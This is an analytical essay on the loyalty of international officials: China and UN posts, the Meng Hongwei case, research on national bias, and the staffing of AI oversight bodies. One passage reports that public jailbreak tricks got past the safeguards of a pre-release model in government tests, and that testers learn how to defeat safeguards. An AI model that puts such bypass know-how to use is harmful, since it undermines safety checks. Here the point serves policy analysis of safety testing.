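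The office admitted part of this in 2017. It said that China and other governments regularly asked such questions, and that it confirmed a name only after accreditation was formally under way and when it saw no obvious security risk. The UN later said that the practice had stopped in 2015, but Reilly maintained that it continued. The UN dismissed her in 2021 for unauthorized contact with the press and other outsiders. She regards the dismissal as retaliation.

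It is still disputed how long the practice lasted and whether it harmed anyone. The answers that the office admits giving were bad enough. An accreditation list may not be secret, but a government that asks about one person by name and gets an answer before the meeting has time to act, and the office had no good way of judging the danger to a family in Xinjiang.

None of this depended on Chinese staff. The manager whom Reilly accused was not Chinese, and the human rights chiefs of those years were a South African and a Jordanian. If her account is right, Beijing got what it wanted by asking officials who preferred not to quarrel with a powerful state. Rules about the nationality of staff would not have prevented this, but a rule requiring the office to tell people when a government asks about them might have.

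### Meng Hongwei's disappearance

Interpol, which passes requests and information between the world's police forces, is not part of the UN. In November 2016 its members elected Meng Hongwei, China's vice-minister of public security, as president. He kept his government job. Interpol's president is unpaid and chairs its executive committee, while a Secretary General, then the German police officer Jürgen Stock, runs the staff. Interpol's constitution requires committee members to represent the organization, not their countries.

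On 25 September 2018 Meng flew to China from France, where Interpol has its headquarters, and disappeared. His wife, who had stayed in Lyon with their children, reported him missing to the French police. On 6 October Stock asked China what had happened. The next day China announced that its anti-corruption agency was investigating Meng, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately. Interpol accepted it and named an acting president, although nobody outside China could ask Meng whether he had resigned freely.

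In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced Meng Hongwei, the former president of Interpol, to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes worth about $2 million. He had pleaded guilty. His wife, who received asylum in France, says the case was political.

Some observers connected Meng's fall with Dolkun Isa, the activist whom Wu had expelled. In February 2018, during Meng's presidency, Interpol cancelled China's long-standing wanted notice for Isa. But Interpol presidents do not decide on individual notices, and no evidence of a connection has appeared. When the Communist Party expelled Meng in 2019, it accused him of corruption and of refusing to carry out the leadership's decisions, without specifying which ones.

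Meng could well have been guilty, since bribery was common among Chinese officials of his generation. If many officials have something to hide, the party can choose when to prosecute one of them, and the others know it. This makes them more dependent on the party than Soviet officials were on their mission in New York, which controlled their pay and appraisals. China had only to wait until Meng came home to remove him as president of an international organization, and it did so without asking any other member state.

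The case is less typical than it looks, since Meng was a serving minister and not an employee of Interpol. But a UN official would have been little safer, since immunity does not cover bribery and would have been hard to enforce while the official was detained in China. The heads of the UN agencies had agreed in 1987 on what to do if a state unlawfully held one of their staff, but Interpol is outside the UN, and it accepted Meng's resignation letter.

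Interpol's members chose a South Korean to finish Meng's term. According to USCC's 2026 list, they elected Wang Yong vice-president for Asia in November 2025. He is also political commissar of the international department in China's Ministry of Public Security, so he is exposed to the same pressure as Meng was.

### What Chinese law and the party require

Almost all Chinese officials senior enough to become candidates for international posts belong to the Communist Party. When they join, they swear to be loyal to the party, carry out its decisions and keep its secrets. They remain members while working abroad. If the party gives them an order about their UN work, they cannot keep both this oath and the UN's.

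China's constitution requires citizens to safeguard the security, honour and interests of the motherland. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to support and cooperate with intelligence work and allows agencies to ask them for help. Chinese officials answer that the law also protects people's legal rights and does not require anyone to break other countries' laws. The supervision law of 2018, which created the agency that detained Meng, covers everyone who exercises public power, including people outside the party. It allows investigators to hold suspects for months without access to a lawyer.

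These rules matter mainly because Chinese officials have no way to refuse them. Other states also expect loyalty from their citizens, but Americans such as William Hinton could challenge the UN loyalty checks in court, and a Chinese official has no comparable court. She also has to consider her family, her pension and whether she can ever safely go home. The three Chinese reporters who broke with Beijing in 1989 thought they could not safely return.

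These duties do not prove that any particular person is disloyal. There is no known case of Beijing using the intelligence law on a UN official, although such a case would probably be secret. Party membership is also a poor test, because nearly every senior candidate is a member, and it does not distinguish the loyal from those who joined at twenty to get a job. In 1953 the UN's tribunal ruled that belonging to a party was not in itself grounds for dismissing an American, and the same should apply to Chinese staff. The UN still has a right to ask whether an official has taken orders.

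### China's case for more posts

Staffing figures give Beijing a good answer to the charge that it is taking over international organizations. In 2024 no state was further below its desirable range for staff in the UN Secretariat than China. The UN system employs well over 100,000 people, of whom 1,641 are Chinese, according to Mint's *China Pushes to Fill Trump's Void Across Range of UN Activities*. That is a third more than before the pandemic. At the IAEA, 39 of more than 1,300 full-time professionals are Chinese, about 3 per cent, although China is building more reactors than any other country.

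China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that "we see ourselves as equals" at the UN. The foreign ministry said that China never manipulates UN affairs for selfish ends, but that claim is harder to accept from a government that rewarded Wu.

Western states also keep posts for themselves. Since the 1940s, the president of the World Bank has been an American and the head of the International Monetary Fund a European, by unwritten agreement. The United States objects to Chinese heads of agencies but treats the top post at UNICEF as its own. Germany and Italy complained in 1930 that Britain and France dominated the senior posts of the League of Nations. China's complaint about Western dominance is better founded, because the numbers support it.

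But China has joined in the practice it criticizes. Besides DESA, it seems to have gained a claim on a managing director's post at the World Bank, where Zhang Wencai replaced another Chinese national, Yang Shaolin, in 2024. China's case would also be much stronger if Beijing were content for the UN to hire Chinese applicants it had not picked, including some who live abroad and dislike the party.

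Courtney Fung, the political scientist who wrote with Lam in 2020, told Mint that the Chinese government gives scholarships to promising people, makes them compete and then sends the best into the UN system. Beijing therefore seems to choose who starts, but it has less control over how they develop. Haoliang Xu, the usual example of the policy's success, began his UN career in 1994 and worked in Kazakhstan, Iran, Timor-Leste and Pakistan before becoming UNDP's second-in-command. He ran the programme for almost six months in 2025 between two permanent heads. After thirty years in the UN, he has a reputation there to protect, which makes him a different sort of appointment from a vice-minister who arrives at the top.

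Mint reports, citing unnamed diplomats, that recent appointments to key nuclear posts at the IAEA have strengthened Beijing's influence. Rafael Grossi replied that the agency hires for skills and expertise, but added that international organizations are not "a bubble of purity and perfection". According to the USCC's 2026 list, Liu Hua, a former vice-minister who became an IAEA deputy head in February 2021, apparently stayed a member of a Chinese political advisory body until that June. This is a reason for concern because, although the body has little power, an international official should not sit on it even briefly.

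### Posts that China did not get

China's candidates often lose. In 2019 it nominated Andy Tsang, a former Hong Kong police chief, to run the UN's office on drugs and crime, but Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Ghada Waly of Egypt. Lam and Fung note that other Security Council members have pressed Chinese diplomats to explain or drop references to the Belt and Road in resolutions. They conclude that Chinese influence in the UN is not monolithic. When Zhao left the ITU at the end of 2022, members had elected an American to replace him, by a huge majority over a Russian. Mint reports that Chinese officials still promote their country's approach to AI at the ITU. They can do this as delegates, without a Chinese national in charge.

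The best-known defeat of a Chinese candidate came in March 2020 at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs the international systems for registering patents and trademarks. China nominated Wang Binying, who had worked at WIPO since 1992 and had been one of its deputy heads since 2009. Her opponents said a country with a poor record of protecting intellectual property should not run the agency. Supporters could point out that Chinese applicants filed almost half of the world's patent applications in 2018. The United States campaigned against her, and Daren Tang of Singapore won the decisive vote by 55 to 28.

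Tang was head of Singapore's patent office when he defeated Wang, who had been an international civil servant for 28 years. Nobody had to show that Wang had ever favoured Beijing in her work. Voters judged her by her government, as Iran later judged French and German inspectors when it removed them from the IAEA's team. This is more excusable in an election, where states may vote for whomever they trust and a losing candidate keeps her job. Wang was still a deputy head of WIPO in April 2026. But it means a long and blameless international career does little to make rival states trust a Chinese official.

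The same question will come up at the WHO in May 2027. On 8 October 2026 China confirmed its nomination of Song Li, a specialist in women's and children's health. *China Confirms Song Li's WHO Leadership Bid* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes her as a current department head at the National Health Commission. Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general*, which followed the WHO's own announcement three weeks later, reports that she left that job and has helped run the All-China Women's Federation, a mass organization under the party's leadership, since 2023. If so, she would come to Geneva from a more political post than the first reports suggested.

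The WHO has needed money since the United States withdrew, and China now pays more in compulsory dues than any other state. Its total for 2025–2026 was $320 million by August. But China gives little beyond its dues and, as The Straits Times' *China plans late entry into WHO leadership race, sources say* notes, is far from filling the gap the United States left. Six other candidates are standing, and the executive board will cut the field to at most three before all the members vote.

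Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Sassmannshausen that after Covid-19 he saw no "global appetite for a Chinese candidate". The next WHO director-general takes office on 16 August 2027, about two weeks after Qu leaves the FAO. If Song loses and China wins no other agency before then, it will be the first time since Margaret Chan took over the WHO in January 2007 that no Chinese national heads a specialized agency.

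## Does an official's nationality change what the organization does?

Wu Hongbo boasted on television, Arkady Shevchenko published a memoir, and the United States caught Kirill Chekotillo touring its research institutes. We know about such officials because something went wrong. An economist who drafts honest reports for twenty years and then retires gets no such attention, so these cases can't show how common disloyalty is or whether nationality usually matters. To find out, political scientists and economists have studied whole groups of officials, including those never accused of anything.

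States do not get posts at random, which makes the results hard to interpret. For example, a fisheries fund might give a coastal state $10 million a year, then $14 million the year after one of the state's nationals becomes head of the fund. But the state's government might have wanted the post because it had decided to expand its fishing fleet, and it might already have hired people to write better applications. If a second coastal state had the same plans, campaigned for the same post and lost, and its grants rose from $10 million to $13 million, the best estimate of what the official did for his country is $1 million, not $4 million.

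Researchers seldom have such a convenient losing contender for comparison. Many instead compare a country with itself, in years with and without one of its nationals in the job. This accounts for a country's long-standing interest in fishing, but not a new one.

### Who gets the senior posts

The United Nations Yearbook used to list the people in about 80 of the Secretariat's most senior posts each year. Between 1947 and 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the most of these posts relative to their population. The United States also had more than its share, and China had much less than its share. This measure favors small countries, since one post in 80 is many times Finland's share of the world's population, but the pattern also holds for larger groups. Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled, such as the United States and Australia, fell from 18 per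 cent of the world's population in 1965 to 13 per cent in 2005, while their share of the senior posts rose from 41 to 45 per cent.

IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* gives figures from New York University's Center on International Cooperation for senior UN appointments between 1995 and 2022. The Western group of states, with 15 per cent of the membership, received 48 per cent of the appointments. The five permanent members of the Security Council, with less than 3 per cent of the membership, received over 20 per cent. Their share is less disproportionate when measured by population, because those five states have about a quarter of the world's people.

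Spending on diplomacy was the best predictor of how many senior posts a country held up to 2007, after controlling for education and corruption, which were proxies for the competence and integrity that Article 101 requires. Democracy, wealth, foreign aid and military spending predicted more posts too, but less reliably. The kind of government also seems to affect whom a state sends. Among more than 1,600 senior UN appointments between 1950 and 2022, populist governments were more likely than others to pick under-qualified people, but only in powerful states.

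All these figures describe who wins posts. Some scholars also use a country's posts to measure its influence over the Secretariat, but this assumes that officials serve their home governments, which is the question in dispute.

### Leaders and their compatriots on the staff

There is better evidence that a senior post brings a country more posts lower down. It covers 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 and compares each country's staff growth in the same agency with and without one of its nationals as head or deputy head. In the year after a year with such a leader, the country's professional staff grew about 4 percentage points faster, which means about four extra people for a country with 100 professionals. Over five years this would add up to some 20 extra people, but that is probably too high because the effect shrinks after the leader's arrival in some versions of the estimate.

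The number of staff from the leader's country had not been growing unusually fast before the leader took office. This counts against the idea that the country was already gaining influence, although a government could decide to push for the top job and the lower ones at the same time. The number of support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not change.

A leader need not break any rule for this to happen. Countries with a national in charge also gave the agency more voluntary funding, especially after 2015, and donors can often propose people for the programmes they pay for. Candidates for top posts sometimes promise such funding, which scholars call a "dowry", during their campaigns. So a government may be buying the extra posts with its contributions, and its national may only be signing the agreement.

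The effect weakened after 2010 for rich countries and grew clearer for developing ones, a group that includes China in this data. But it is an average over many countries, and no study appears to isolate how a Chinese head affects an agency's decisions. Such a study would be difficult because China led only a handful of agencies, mostly in the same few years, while its contributions to the UN system were rising anyway. Researchers also cannot observe what the FAO would have done in 2020 if Qu Dongyu had lost the election to lead it.

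In *The long march through the institutions*, Parízek and Stephen (2021) followed staff from Brazil, Russia, India and China at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the UN system over two decades. Their summary, *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, reports that the IMF had 43 Chinese staff in 2004 and 99 in 2015, under European heads throughout. China's economy grew more than fivefold in dollar terms over the same years. Parízek and Stephen found only a loose link between staffing and economic size. China's record across the organizations was mixed and Russia's was poor. Their work is useful for showing how slowly secretariats change, but they counted staff and did not examine what those staff did.

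In one study of 14 UN agencies, those whose professional staff came from fewer countries tended to get lower performance ratings. This is weak evidence that mixed teams do better work, because the sample is very small and the ratings come from Western donor governments and a network of donors, who may prefer agencies that work as they would.

### Money and policy

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, compared the loans that developing countries received from the World Bank's two main lending arms with and without a seat on its Board of Executive Directors. The board makes most of the Bank's major decisions, and only some countries have a national on it at any time. Countries on the board could expect more than double the funding. An earlier version, *Corporate Misgovernance at the World Bank*, estimated that a seat roughly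 doubled funding from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries.

A doubling is a very large effect, but the finding is about the value of a board seat and is easy to misapply to international civil servants. A country may seek a seat because it plans to borrow, as in the fisheries example. More importantly, governments appoint or elect directors to speak for them, so a director who argues for a loan to his own country is doing roughly what it sent him to do. A UN official who did the same would be breaking her oath.

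Members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, are closer to UN officials, because they may not take instructions from any government. The economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the commissioners for agriculture, who controlled the largest part of the EU budget. They estimated that a country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year, while its national held the job. This is probably the strongest evidence that nationality can change decisions in a body whose leaders have promised independence. But commissioners are politicians nominated by governments, and they often return to politics at home. A mid-level secretariat economist lacks their power over money and doesn't have the same reason to please voters.

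Copelovitch and Rickard's *Partisan technocrats* (2021) is often cited in the same debate, but they studied the political views of the IMF's Managing Director, not nationality. They found that the Fund demanded less labour market liberalization in exchange for its loans when the director was left of centre. Liberalization conditions typically make it easier for employers to dismiss people and make jobs less secure. Every Managing Director has been European, so the Fund's history can't show what a Chinese or Indian one would do. There have also been few directors, and a change of director can coincide with a change in economic fashion.

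Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, extends the argument to ordinary staff, arguing that an organization's policies may differ with the ideology of the official who designs them. This makes national bias harder to identify. Suppose American economists on a staff recommend freer labour markets more often than their French colleagues. They may be following their government's instructions, which would breach Article 100, or they may believe what they learned at university, which would not.

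Favouritism can also start with private people. The committee that investigated the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq reported in 2005 that companies and individuals commonly asked officials from their own country for help. An official who speeds up a compatriot's contract has favoured her country, though her government may not know about it.

### Seconded officials at the European Commission

The European Commission borrows officials from national governments, as UNSCOM did, and calls them seconded national experts. Jean Monnet, who had been Eric Drummond's deputy at the League of Nations, wanted the Commission's forerunner, the High Authority of 1952, to rely on experts on loan. Seconded experts work on almost the same footing as permanent officials, although their home employers normally keep paying them. In theory, they should be the easiest staff for a government to control.

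Between January and April 2011, the political scientists Trondal, Murdoch and Geys sent a survey to all 1,098 experts then at the European Commission, and about 400 are in the sample. They concluded that the experts were likely to be relatively independent of their home governments in practice (*The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission*, Policy & Politics, 2015). The experts also felt more attached to the Commission than their incentives would suggest, above all when they thought it treated them like permanent staff (*National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, LSE, 2015). The attachment could have come first, since people who already like an employer tend to think that it treats them well.

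In a separate article with Murdoch, Trondal found that the experts were mainly loyal to the institution they were serving at the time, and thought this should end the fear that they serve several masters. That conclusion is too strong, because the experts described their own behaviour, and few people who were passing documents to a ministry would admit it in a survey. The two thirds or so missing from the sample may also differ from those in it. The survey is much better evidence about ordinary work, such as whose arguments an expert listens to when she drafts a proposal. Its results on this point match those of the interviews and surveys behind *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, in which current and former experts described following their department, their profession and the EU's common interest far more than their governments.

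The same research found that secondment hardly ever creates lasting loyalty to the EU. Experts who fit in well in Brussels seem to fit in just as well when they return to their ministry. This eases concerns about the drafts they write while on loan more than concerns about what they learn there. An expert who has spent four years on a confidential file still remembers it when she returns to an employer who is again entitled to her loyalty.

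### Why none of this would reveal a leak

Research on leaders and commissioners, like research on seats at the World Bank, finds that some countries gain posts or money when one of their nationals has power over how these are allocated. The gains are largest when that person is a politician or openly represents their country. There is little sign of a consistent national bias in the work of lower-ranking officials, though the evidence is mostly their own accounts.

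The research does not show whether officials leak to their governments, because it measures only posts, loans, budget shares and answers to questionnaires. Two officials whose drafts are equally fair look identical in these data sets, even if one of them sends every draft to her country's mission. A researcher could search for traces of leaks, such as a government that always has its reply ready on the day a report comes out, but a good guess or an authorized briefing would produce the same result.

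Average loyalty is a poor guide to the risk. If one inspector in four hundred told her government where a rival state kept its uranium, the group's average loyalty would hardly change, but the rival would have good reason to refuse entry to all of them.

### Rivals' nationals and allies' nationals

No study compares how nationals of rival powers and nationals of allies behave in the same secretariat. The European Commission's seconded experts come mostly from EU member states, which have disputes over fishing and subsidies but are bound together by treaty. Their independence is therefore weak evidence of how an official would behave if her government regarded most of her colleagues' governments as enemies.

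A survey would also be least reliable where governments control their nationals most tightly, because staff with little to fear from their governments are the most likely to answer candidly. If a researcher had sent a questionnaire to the UN's Soviet staff in 1985, they would have had to think about the security officer at the Soviet mission, and they would have described themselves as model international civil servants.

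Leaders treat nationals of friendly countries differently when they hire. In data on 25 agencies, a country tended to gain professional staff when nationals of states that voted with it in the General Assembly held the top jobs. This was true even when the two countries spoke different languages, so it wasn't only a matter of convenience. The pattern was clearest for developing countries. Heads of agencies, or the governments behind them, may prefer nationals of friendly countries, but the finding doesn't show that other nationals would have done worse work.

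Rivals' nationals are also treated differently after they are hired. Clark, a political scientist, argues in a working paper that because the quality of an official is hard to see, the World Bank and the IMF send people with a prestigious nationality, background or gender to negotiate with economically powerful states. At the UN, member states took sensitive business away from the department that Soviet officials ran. If rivals' nationals did little harm, the reason may be that they had no important work to do.

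Who counts as a rival also changes. Since the 1980s, Western Europe's votes in the General Assembly have moved away from those of the United States. Europeans took over many of the senior posts that Americans gave up, so counting them as permanent American allies would overstate Washington's influence.

The cases in earlier sections suggest that a government's hold over an official matters more than its rivalry with other states. Soviet and Chinese officials on secondment depended on their missions for pay and renewal, while most Americans, once they had passed the loyalty check, did not. A test would compare officials of one nationality doing similar work in the same secretariat, some on career contracts and some on secondment. The Soviet Union's 1988 policy change could have made this comparison possible, but hardly any Soviet officials had career contracts by the end of 1990, and the country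 dissolved a year later.

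## Who staffs the international AI bodies that exist

No organization yet employs Americans, Chinese and other nationals to examine advanced AI systems together and keep what they learn confidential. Several bodies do part of that work. The UN has a panel of scientists, about thirty governments nominate advisers to a scientific report on AI safety, and some governments run testing institutes. China has founded an AI organization, WAICO, in Shanghai, and agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue with the United States.

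| Body | Who chooses its people | Who employs them | Nationality rule | Confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Their usual employers | At most two of 40 from one country | Its own drafts |
| UN office serving the panel | Secretary-General | The UN | The UN's ordinary hiring rules | The panel's drafts |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses writers, governments nominate advisers | Their usual employers, but mainly Britain for the secretariat | None for writers | Its own drafts |
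| National AI institutes | Each government | Each government | Usually favours citizens | Unreleased AI models |
| WAICO | Not yet clear | WAICO | None announced | Probably little |
| US–China dialogue | Each government | Each government | Each sends its own officials | Whatever each side discloses |

### The UN's panel and the office that serves it

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 to review research on AI and report on it every year. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from that July, limited the panel to non-military AI. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to issue an open call, consider governments' nominees and recommend 40 experts, balanced by region. At most two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

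More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on artificial intelligence, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them together with the ITU and UNESCO. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people whom Secretary-General Guterres had recommended. They serve three-year terms in their personal capacity.

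Home governments have much less control over selection for the panel than the Soviet Union had when it sent the UN its short lists. A government can nominate someone, but its candidate competes with thousands of others. The limit of two members per nationality is the same for every state. The United States has a desirable range of hundreds of posts in the Secretariat. On the panel it can have at most two seats, the same as Latvia, even though American companies build many of the most advanced AI systems.

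The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. It objected that the panel's mandate went too far, which is little evidence of whether Washington trusted the members.

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI include two Americans, an Iranian, an Israeli and a Russian, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran sixteen days after the Assembly appointed the panel. The panel first met three days after the attack and published a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It is encouraging that a panel with members from states at war produced a joint report in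 four months. But a review of published research is a much easier test than an inspection, and outsiders don't know what the members argued about or left out.

Members serve in a personal capacity but keep their usual jobs, so they can still depend on their governments. A scientist at a state university in Moscow or Tehran relies on the state for her salary, and she will need that job, or another at home, when her term ends in February 2029.

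Employers and donors may matter as much as governments. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies. The limit of two members per affiliation doesn't prevent this, because scientists at different universities can share a donor. It isn't obvious which way such ties would push members, since an investor in AI companies may want good news about AI, while a donor who worries about the technology may want the opposite.

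Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a tension between governments' need for assessments attuned to political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The founders of the UN's AI panel tried to meet both needs by having the General Assembly vote on the members and then leaving them alone. According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would set their own priorities and working methods.

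The panel's members have other work, so the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies organizes their meetings and helps with the report. The UN set up the office in January 2025 under Amandeep Gill, a former Indian diplomat. Its staff are ordinary UN officials under the UN oath. The panel's 40 scientists are not, so the UN could not dismiss one of them from her job for showing a draft to her embassy.

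### A report that British officials organize

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the roughly one hundred experts who write the report. Some thirty governments, together with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says.

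The secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, with some help from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Most of its staff are therefore British civil servants, who serve the British government. The arrangement resembles the nineteenth-century telegraph bureau that Swiss authorities supervised, and both worked because the host had little to gain from cheating. Britain could influence the report through the budget, the timetable or the choice of staff, but no evidence has come out that it has. Readers can also check whether the report's cited sources support its conclusions.

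Both reports rest on published studies, so the loyalty problem is still mild for the people who write them. A government can read the same studies as the UN panel, so its only reason to ask a member for a draft is to see the panel's findings early, as the diplomat wanted to in this report's opening example. That advantage ends on publication day and does not threaten any other state's security.

Relying on published evidence causes delay. According to Xinhua, the UN panel warned in its preliminary report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The company that builds a new system holds much of the earliest evidence about it. A body that waits for publication has few secrets that could leak, but it may find out about a dangerous capability months after the developer did.

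### China's organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. None was a member of the G7 or the EU, as *Waico*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times, notes. By November the number of signatories had reached 38. Pakistan's foreign minister put it at about 50, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA, but he may have been counting states that had only promised to join.

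The WAICO agreement creates a Council of member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, WAICO was still settling its leadership after the ceremony. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement's main articles on membership, voting and money, and mentions no staff oath, no rule on staff nationality and no ban on instructions from governments. The staff regulations could still add these, as happened at the League of Nations two years after it began work.

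It therefore matters who will be on the Council when it writes those regulations. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications. China was the first state to approve it, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's approval took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, so at most one more would be needed. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting, with two thirds of all members as a quorum. Magliveras points out that with three members, two would be enough for a quorum and a single vote in favour could carry a decision. This would happen only if the other member present abstained. China and one or two partners could thus settle the terms of employment before most signatories had a vote. The first Council meeting was due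 in mid-December.

WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. A secretariat that depends on a few donors has a reason to please them, and the likely donors include the Chinese companies whose products it may recommend.

Basing WAICO in Shanghai adds to the risk. A Chinese national at UN headquarters in New York lives outside her government's reach, but at WAICO she would work under Chinese law, and ministries could easily call her in. Americans at the UN had this problem in 1952, when senators and a grand jury could summon them. All staff in Shanghai would need immunity for their official work, and Chinese staff would need it most.

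But WAICO will probably hold few secrets. A July Xinhua dispatch describes it as a platform for exchange that will place no unnecessary restrictions on its members' AI development. Its priorities are training, joint research and matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and its agreement limits it to civilian AI. Biased advice is a more likely problem than leaks. If a health ministry in Zambia asked WAICO which system to buy, its advice could favour a Chinese supplier without anyone leaking anything. SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

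Other members have started making their own plans for the organization. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials suggested a department for AI ethics at what it calls WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, and said that some members liked the idea. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in the *People's Daily* to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

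### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular direct talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Axios reported that month that Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement uses the name China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

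The dialogue has no loyalty problem because each participant openly works for one government. It needs no oath or nationality rule, and each government decides which secrets to tell the other. But it includes nobody whom both governments have reason to believe. If an American company lost control of an AI system and Washington told Beijing through the dialogue that it had contained the damage, Chinese officials would have to take the American government's word or rely on their own spies. An international staff could in principle inspect the system and report to both governments.

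### Unreleased models in the national institutes

The people who do see secret AI systems work for governments. The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their main new models before release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its biological, cyber and programming abilities and its safeguards. In most of the American tests, publicly known tricks got past the safeguards.

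Through this work, testers learn how good the next model is, which a rival company would want to know, and how to defeat its safeguards, which a criminal would want to know. An intelligence service might want both. The institutes protect this information partly by restricting whom they employ. A 1976 executive order reserves most American civil service jobs for US nationals, and Britain opens most of its own to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. Officials who handle secrets also go through security checks, and in Britain the Official Secrets Act binds them.

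These testers work for their own government, so they face no conflict between it and an international employer. If a minister asks to see a result early, the tester can hand it over. The difficulty comes when the government asks others to believe the result. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation which found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed worse than American models and were easier to misuse. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented this as proof of American superiority. The tests may well have been sound, but a Chinese official had good reason to be suspicious because the testers worked for Lutnick. Others could repeat the tests because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, but they could not have done so with an unreleased model.

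The institutes cooperate through a network that ten members founded in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. Britain now coordinates the network, which has no international staff of its own. Members send their own officials to compare methods and run joint tests. For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. This let them work together without sharing secrets. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models together, but they are close allies who have exchanged intelligence since the 1940s.

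The European AI Office, the EU's member in the network, comes closest to having an international staff with access to company secrets. It is part of the European Commission, whose officials may not take instructions from any government, although the office can also borrow national experts. Under the EU's AI Act it can require companies to hand over documents and, if necessary, give it access to their models, while the British institute can only ask for them. The office must keep what it learns confidential. EU rules normally reserve its permanent posts for citizens of member states, so it has not had to decide whether an American and a Chinese official could work on the same confidential file.

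## Staffing rules for an AI safety secretariat, tested against the cases

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems and raised the idea of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a body that would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Either body would need staff, and many of the people who have inside knowledge of the most advanced systems work for American or Chinese companies.

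### What the proposals say about staff

People who draft AI treaties have written far more about limits and powers than about personnel. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and left the enforcing agency to later negotiations. Villalobos and Maas noted in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that very few proposals had discussed treaty models or design. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans for an AI safety agency, a commission for safety and cooperation, and an organization that would certify whole states. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, suggests a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a way of settling disputes.

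A more detailed blueprint came with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI far beyond human ability to wipe out humanity. Article III of the draft treaty on the book's website would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The council could appoint or recall a Director-General by a two-thirds vote, and the term would be four years, renewable once. The article names seven divisions of the agency's secretariat and sets out its budget. It has no rules on recruitment, staff nationality or whether staff may take instructions from governments, all of which the UN Charter covers in two short articles.

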